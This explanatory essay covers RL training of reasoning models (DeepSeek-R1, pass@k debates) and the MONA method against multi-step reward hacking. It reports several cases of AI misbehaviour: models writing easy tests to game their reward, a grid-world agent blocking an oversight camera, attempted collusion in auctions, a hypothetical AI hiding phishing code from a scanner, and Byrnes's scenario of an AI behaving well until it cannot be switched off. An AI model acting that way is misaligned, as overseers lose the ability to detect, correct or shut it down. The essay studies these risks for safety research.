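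DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model with 671 billion parameters and gave it no examples of worked reasoning. The model received one reward for a right answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Neither reward depended on what the reasoning contained. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

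The model's solutions grew much longer during training. It began to check its work, revisit earlier steps and try other approaches, and at one point it suddenly used the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had left out human examples because it suspected they would limit what the model could explore. The result fits that idea but doesn't test it, since the company did not train the same model on step rewards for comparison.

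Roitman (2026) argues in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* that a reward for every step would have kept this self-correction from emerging. This is an argument from a textbook, not an experimental result, but an example shows how it could happen. Suppose a model makes a mistake in its third step, notices it in the fifth and ends with the right answer. An outcome reward gives it full credit. If the reward is the lowest step score, the whole attempt gets the third step's low score even though the model corrected its mistake. If the reward is for changes in the success rate, the model loses a little at the mistake and gains it back at the correction.

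DeepSeek did reward one property of the reasoning in its later model, DeepSeek-R1. The first version mixed English and Chinese in its working, so the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier for people to read but slightly lowered performance. The loss may be worth accepting, because readable steps matter to people who want to oversee how a model works.

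The company used trained scoring models only for tasks without a checkable answer, such as writing. Some of these models score responses by how much people would like them. The company used those for only the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking.

Outcome rewards worked only when the base model was good enough to succeed sometimes. In DeepSeek's early trials, models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not really improve on the AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A specialised 7B maths model did better, at 22.3 per cent. Smaller models gained far more from learning from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions, a method called distillation, than from outcome rewards. A 32B model scored 47.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME after training with outcome rewards, and 72.6 per cent after distillation instead.

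### New reasoning or better odds?

Both sides of the dispute about outcome training agree that it makes models more accurate. They disagree about whether a trained model can solve problems that its base model could not solve at all. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves each of them in 5 per cent of attempts. The trained model solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the base model averages 5 per cent and the trained model averages 45 per cent. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

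Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in maths, programming and questions about images. Trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32B base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one run, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share the model could solve in 256 attempts fell. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved.

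Guessing could explain some of this. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have about a 64 per cent chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For five of six such AIME problems, the base model produced at least one solution with correct reasoning. The programming results are stronger evidence, because a random guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests.

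Xumeng Wen and colleagues replied in 2025 with a stricter measure that counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They reported that, by this measure, a trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems even with many attempts. Six problems are too few to show which account of the guessing is right in general.

Other researchers reply that the usual training stops too early or uses the wrong problems. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5B model for much longer than usual on a wide range of tasks. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training stalls on problems the model never solves, because they give it nothing to learn from, and proposes a curriculum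 to get past the base model's limits. A model that solves a hard problem once in 100,000 attempts will almost never learn from it directly. If practice on easier problems raises that to once in 100, some groups of attempts will contain a success.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods. They suggest that better exploration, longer training or more interaction with an environment might lead to new reasoning, and they leave open whether much larger training runs would let the trained model overtake the base model. They found that distillation does widen the range of problems a model can solve, because it brings in methods from a stronger model. Verma agrees with them after testing a 14B model with up to 64 attempts per problem.

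Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined where in a solution the improvement arises. They compared a 4B base model with a version trained on outcomes, using 120 AIME problems. In their main experiment, the base model wrote the solution except where the two models' most likely next tokens, given the solution so far, differed. At those positions, about 4 per cent of the total, they used the trained model's token.

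| Method | Solved on the first attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, sharpened at selected positions | 9.8% | 24.2% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice where the two disagree | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The sharpened version tests the simplest explanation of training, that it makes the base model's most likely solutions even more likely. Sharpening raises the base model's probabilities to the fourth power, so a solution that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This helped on an easier maths test but not on the AIME problems, so sharpening doesn't explain the improvement from training, at least for this model.

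But the base model could write 96 per cent of a good solution when another model made the remaining choices. Those choices changed the text that followed. The mixed solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, nearly twice as many as the base model's, and one opening word accounted for about a third of the improvement. This fits Yue and colleagues' view that the base model already has most of the necessary skill. It also shows that training can teach a model to make a few choices it would not have made on its own.

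With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture solved 67.5 per cent of the problems and the trained model 61.4 per cent, so training had also made the model lose some solutions it could otherwise have found. The mixture has to run both models for every token, so it is useful for studying training but is not a practical replacement. Zhang and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment with an 8B and a 3B model and got similar results. Their study, like the others in this dispute, needs the base model as well as the trained one. The largest models in these comparisons have 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1, so the comparisons don't settle the question for the most capable systems.

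Pass@k also can't show whether a model's method is new, because it measures only whether the model solved the problem. AlphaGo's Move 37 had an estimated probability of 1 in 10,000 in human play, so a program that only imitated people would have about a 63 per cent chance of playing it at least once in 10,000 tries. By the reasoning behind pass@k, that program could already play the move. Unlike AlphaGo, though, it would have no basis for choosing the move over the ones people usually play.

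## Should an AI be held to steps its overseers understand?

Some AI safety researchers think an AI should be held to steps its overseers understand when nobody can reliably check its results and a mistake could do serious harm. The AI then has little reason to learn harmful strategies that its overseers fail to recognise, though it also won't learn good ones they fail to recognise. Designers of step rewards usually regard that loss as a defect, but a training method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) deliberately accepts it to discourage the harmful strategies. Critics reply that MONA could leave an AI unable to do much of value, and that an AI trained this way could still become dangerous.

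### From approval to process

In 2014 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which choose actions by how highly an overseer would rate them rather than by the outcomes they expect. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay by Ought, the organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, extends this thinking to machine learning in general. Ought gives Christiano and Jonathan Uesato most of the credit for any new ideas in the essay.

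The essay contrasts systems that learn from final results with systems built out of steps that people understand, where each step gets its own feedback. Engineers had to rely on understandable steps for the James Webb Space Telescope because they couldn't launch a thousand telescopes and keep the design that worked best. They trusted the telescope because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

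Ought gives two reasons for preferring such systems. For some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, the outcome arrives too late to learn from. Where an outcome can be measured, a capable system may eventually find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the work. Ought also acknowledges that the historical evidence favors training on outcomes, since in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results replaced systems made of understandable parts. DeepSeek's later success with outcome rewards fits the same pattern.

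Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI strategy, described a training procedure based on this idea, which he says he got mainly from Christiano. Steven Byrnes (2023) sets out the procedure in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, written after a long exchange with Karnofsky. The AI thinks for a while with no access to people or the live internet, then proposes a step, such as sending an email. Usually the step goes ahead, but occasionally an auditor stops the process and judges how good the proposal looks before anyone carries it out. That judgement is the only training signal, and it changes only the thinking that led to that proposal. What happens after an email is sent doesn't affect training, so training can't reward the AI for having manipulated the recipient.

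### How MONA works

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, turned a similar idea into a formal method and tested it. The method aims to prevent specification gaming that takes several steps, at least two of which are useless without each other. For example, covering a camera earns an agent nothing, but it may let the agent later collect a reward that the camera would have prevented.

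Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + E[γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the following steps. An action that earns nothing now can still be the best one if it leads to enough reward later.

Myopic optimisation removes everything after the first term, so the agent maximises only

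r(s, a)

This is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. In the earlier three-state task with a bonus of 3 for each entry into B, an ordinary agent did best by moving back and forth between A and B forever. A myopic agent at B goes to the goal, because it gets 10 for that step and 0 for going back to A. It ignores the bonus for returning to B because that would come one step later.

A myopic agent can't plan, though. Suppose the goal is two moves from B, with an extra state C in between. Going to C and going back to A both earn 0 immediately, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. MONA therefore adds a second term, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later:

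r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

If the overseer gives a reward of 8 for moving to C and nothing for going back, the agent moves to C. The agent still considers only its next reward, but the overseer looked ahead when setting that reward.

Farquhar and colleagues describe approval as a kind of reward shaping. Unlike potential-based step rewards, it isn't meant to leave the best behaviour unchanged. Their method, MONA, treats each step separately, so approval doesn't cancel out over an episode. An overseer who dislikes a route can therefore make the agent avoid it, even if it would have led to the highest return.

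The agent gains nothing by setting up later rewards, even if it knows how, because those rewards train only the later actions. Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a diagram of causes and effects. In ordinary training, arrows lead from an action through the states that follow it to every later reward, and all of those rewards count towards the choice of that action. In MONA, only the immediate reward and the approval count. The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for instance by making a bad step look good.

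### A model that writes its own tests

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, which a fixed copy of the model scored for correctness but not for how well they covered the problem. It then wrote a program. Its reward was mainly the share of its own tests that the program passed, and the score for the tests counted a tenth as much.

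One of the problems asks for a program that checks whether a triangle is isosceles. A model could write ten correct tests that all use isosceles triangles, then a program that always answers "True". Suppose easy tests like these and more varied ones both get full marks, and the model's program passes all the easy tests but only 60 per cent of the varied ones.

| | Varied tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
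| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the program | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total that counts towards the choice of tests in ordinary training | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Total that counts towards the choice of tests in MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training favours the easy tests, while MONA favours neither easy tests nor hard ones. If easy tests were also easier to get right, even MONA would favour them slightly.

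Farquhar and colleagues trained ten models with each method, using the same rewards. The models with ordinary training learned to write easy tests and earned more measured reward than the MONA models. But their programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests not used in training, where the MONA models did better. Models in both groups tried the loophole during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

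Both groups received a step reward for their tests, so grading the steps did not by itself prevent the gaming. Keeping the reward for the program from influencing how the model wrote its tests did prevent it. Many systems that grade a language model's reasoning step by step still add those grades to the score for the final result, which leaves the incentive for gaming in place.

The experiment was artificial in some ways. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, which left training something to improve. They think this subtly affected what the model explored. They also designed the task to contain a loophole. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion in another environment, where agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The agents tried several ways of colluding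 but never settled on one, so that experiment couldn't show whether MONA would have prevented it.

### A camera that the agent can block

Farquhar and colleagues used a small grid world to study longer sequences of actions. An agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 on every step. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. If rewards are not discounted, the second box increases the total reward as long as it takes fewer than 100 extra moves, and an episode lasts at most 50.

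The researchers trained agents to look different numbers of steps ahead, taking the approval from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended. An agent that looked one step ahead, as in MONA, put one box in the hole and left the camera alone. Agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera.

They then added random errors to the approval. An agent that looked only one step ahead failed more often, and it had to look further ahead to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a setting at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera. But they could see whether the camera was blocked. A designer who can't detect the gaming couldn't tell this way when the agent was looking too far ahead.

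An agent that looks less far ahead isn't guaranteed to be safer. It can take the first step of a harmful plan by accident, if that step happens to earn a good reward itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider discovering a loophole by accident much less dangerous than searching for one, and think a myopic agent is unlikely in practice to stumble on an elaborate loophole. Looking further ahead doesn't always earn more reward, either. In an example they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead has a return of 91, and one that looks two steps ahead has a return of −91.

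### Why approval has to come before the outcome

An overseer might judge a step by trying it out. In the programming task, the overseer could give the model's tests to another model, let that model write a program, and approve of the tests if the program passes. Easy tests would then get high approval, and a myopic agent would learn to write them. The approval would pass the second reward back to the first step, even though training would not. In a third experiment, on loan applications, MONA stopped a language model from passing on information it was supposed to leave out, but the problem came back when the approval depended on the decisions that followed.

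This rules out methods such as Math-Shepherd, which labels steps according to the final answers that follow. Such labels can reward an unexpected trick, but they can also reward a step that improves the measured result in a way nobody wants. Under MONA, the model could learn the trick only if an overseer saw why it might help.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of deciding on approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

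| What the overseer does | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help them finish the task themselves | Excludes plans they could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on | Excludes plans whose value they cannot see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from gaming |
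| Finishes the task themselves, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent can nudge them into completing its plan unawares |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Allows any gaming that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task in the real environment | Is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that predicting the step's usefulness will often be the right choice, since people can judge many plans they could not have thought of or carried out. But they left testing the whole range to others.

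Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, made a start on this with the camera task by replacing exact approval with estimates from two trained models. One estimated the probability that the agent would do the task as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it would game the task. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

| Training | Gamed the task | Did the task as intended |
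|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The upper two rows come from data that the original researchers released, and those agents trained for about a million steps. The agent in the bottom row trained for only 1,536. It failed at the simple task nearly nine times in ten, so it may not have learned enough to block a camera either, and its lack of gaming is weak evidence of safety. Heath also attributes the poor performance to too little training. Even with longer training, the design would require someone to label examples of gaming before a model could learn to predict it, but MONA is intended for cases where the overseer can't recognise gaming.

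### Outperforming the overseer

Farquhar and colleagues write that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people. But they argue that a MONA agent could still become much better than people at a task. In their proof, the overseer's approval of each action equals the return an expert would get by taking over immediately afterwards. An agent that always picks the action with the highest total of immediate reward and approval then does at least as well as the expert from every state.

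Suppose an expert always turns left at a junction and gets 10. The expert could get 12 by turning right, but has never thought to try it. An agent that imitates the expert turns left. A MONA agent turns right, and it can improve on the expert again at the next junction. There is also a road straight ahead, where a brilliant driver could get 20 but the expert would get lost and end up with 4. The MONA agent never takes that road, because the overseer's approval reflects how well the expert could do from there. Move 37 was this kind of choice, at least for the players who first thought it was a mistake.

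The researchers also prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval reflects what an optimal agent would achieve. As with ideal potentials, anyone who could supply that approval would already have solved the task.

Both proofs assume the overseer's approval is exactly right. A real overseer makes mistakes, and an agent that picks the highest-rated action tends to pick one the overseer has overrated. If 1,000 proposals are equally good and their ratings contain independent random errors that follow a bell curve, the top-rated proposal will on average be overrated by about three standard deviations. Giving the agent more proposals to choose from therefore gives it more chances to outperform the expert, but also increases how much the overseer's errors can mislead it.

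MONA does not prevent gaming within a single step. In the programming task, the model could write a program that recognises each of its ten tests and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. A chatbot can tell users what they want to hear in a single reply. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can usually detect such gaming more easily than a plan spread over many steps. They advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. As with closely spaced milestones, smaller steps leave the agent less freedom. The researchers accept that a very capable AI might need very short steps.

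The 2025 MONA paper advised developers to monitor the systems of the time for gaming, and didn't recommend MONA for them. It predicts that monitoring will become less reliable, particularly if developers also train against it. In its example, an AI that learns to make money on a computer starts sending phishing emails with malicious code, and a scanner detects the code. If ordinary training then penalises the AI whenever the scanner finds something, the AI may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this unless compressing the code looked more useful to the overseer.

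### What an auditor cannot judge

Byrnes accepts that supervising proposals in this way would, as intended, stop training from accidentally rewarding an AI for gaining money or influence in ways its overseers hadn't noticed. His main objection is that a powerful AI trained this way might be too limited to achieve anything significant.

An auditor usually knows less about a project than the AI working on it. In Byrnes's example, an AI designing an aeroplane proposes to ask a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel. The question might be excellent, but the auditor can't tell without knowing a great deal about the design so far. Because the AI aims only for a good rating, whether or not the aeroplane flies, the auditor has to pick out the useful question from perhaps a million that sound just as reasonable. To do that, the auditor might have to repeat much of the project.

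The auditor also can't see what the AI needs to find out. Suppose an AI working on a laser sensor asks to buy a safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure about one of the rules. It may already know the rule and have learned that such requests get good ratings. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but this is a poor guide to what the AI knows. Training therefore favours requests that look useful to an auditor, which may not be the ones that would resolve the AI's uncertainty.

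Byrnes adds that an AI under this kind of supervision won't take good actions if people can't follow the reasons for them, and he too gives Move 37 as the example. Farquhar and colleagues accept this as a drawback of the method.

Their paper contains partial answers to the problem of context. The AI can explain why a step is a good idea before the overseer rates it. The overseer can also spend far longer on a rating than the AI spent on the step, and even commission a research project, because the ratings can be prepared before training. In Karnofsky's version, auditors examine only a small share of the steps, which makes thorough audits more practical. The camera task suggests that imperfect approval can be good enough, but it takes place on a small grid, with no project history that an auditor could be missing. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that explanations give the AI another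 way to mislead. None of these measures would show an overseer what the AI already knows, so the objection about information remains largely unanswered.

Karnofsky's replies to Byrnes mostly concern danger rather than usefulness. He accepts that the AI would learn to make its proposals look better than they are, but argues that this habit is unlikely to lead to an AI escaping human control. Byrnes tends to agree. They disagree about goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that matched the rewards during training but leads to different behaviour in new situations. To predict what an auditor will think of a step, the AI has to consider what the step would cause, and Byrnes expects it to develop preferences about those consequences. The AI might not act on these preferences until it had an opportunity unlike anything in training, and a bad rating would then come too late.

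Karnofsky considers this possible but noticeably less likely than the danger that MONA addresses, in which training itself rewards the pursuit of outcomes nobody wanted. The disagreement depends on what future AI systems will be like, and the MONA experiments don't test that. Byrnes assumes systems that learn mostly by reinforcement and plan with their own model of the world. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models and worries that he has missed good counterarguments.

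### Learning from consequences instead

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, recommend almost the opposite of MONA. David Silver was a leader of the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton helped to found modern reinforcement learning. MONA depends for its safety on a human rating an action without seeing what it leads to, which Silver and Sutton call "human prejudgement". They argue that this usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on an agent's performance, because the agent can't discover strategies that the human rater underestimates.

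The proof about the expert at the junction suggests that such agents can achieve somewhat more than Silver and Sutton imply when they write that these agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. An agent can combine steps that people recognise as good into a performance that no person could match. But according to both papers, it won't learn strategies whose steps people underrate.

Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from grounded rewards, which come from an action's effects on the world. A language tutor could learn from its students' exam results, and a cookery assistant from whether people enjoyed the cake rather than an expert's opinion of the recipe. They point out that an AI trained a thousand years ago to reason as people did then might have explained physical events in religious terms. It could have moved beyond those explanations only by testing them against the world.

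Their best evidence comes from mathematics. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, started with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human work and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs quite unlike those of human mathematicians. The checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to understand AlphaProof's strategy to trust the result. The case for holding an AI to understandable steps is weak in such a task, but stronger for goals such as health or profit, where an AI can raise the measured result without achieving what people want.

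Silver and Sutton also suggest a way to handle those goals. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps into a reward, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. They concede that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that people may find non-human reasoning harder to interpret. They also say that adjusting the reward can't guarantee perfect alignment with what people want. But they expect that people could often correct a bad reward before it did great harm, and that slow real-world trials would limit how fast such agents improve. Silver now has a company, Ineffable Intelligence, that pursues the idea. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, says in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company trains agents entirely without human data.

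Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that such agents could become extremely capable, but thinks the plan for controlling them would fail. An AI rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could strap the tracker to a paint shaker, or force its user to exercise. Designers now deal with such behaviour by switching the agent off and changing the reward, as they could have done with the boat that circled in a lagoon. Byrnes argues that a sufficiently capable AI would expect this and plan around it, for example by behaving well until nobody could switch it off. Users could then no longer correct the AI through their feedback.

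His later *Reward Function Design* extends the argument to any reward that depends only on visible behaviour. If an AI loses reward whenever someone catches it lying, it can learn to avoid getting caught instead of learning not to lie. An overseer who sees only the step that a MONA agent proposes has the same problem. Byrnes would prefer rewards that also depend on what happens inside the AI. He believes human social instincts work this way, but he has not yet worked out how to build such rewards for an AI.
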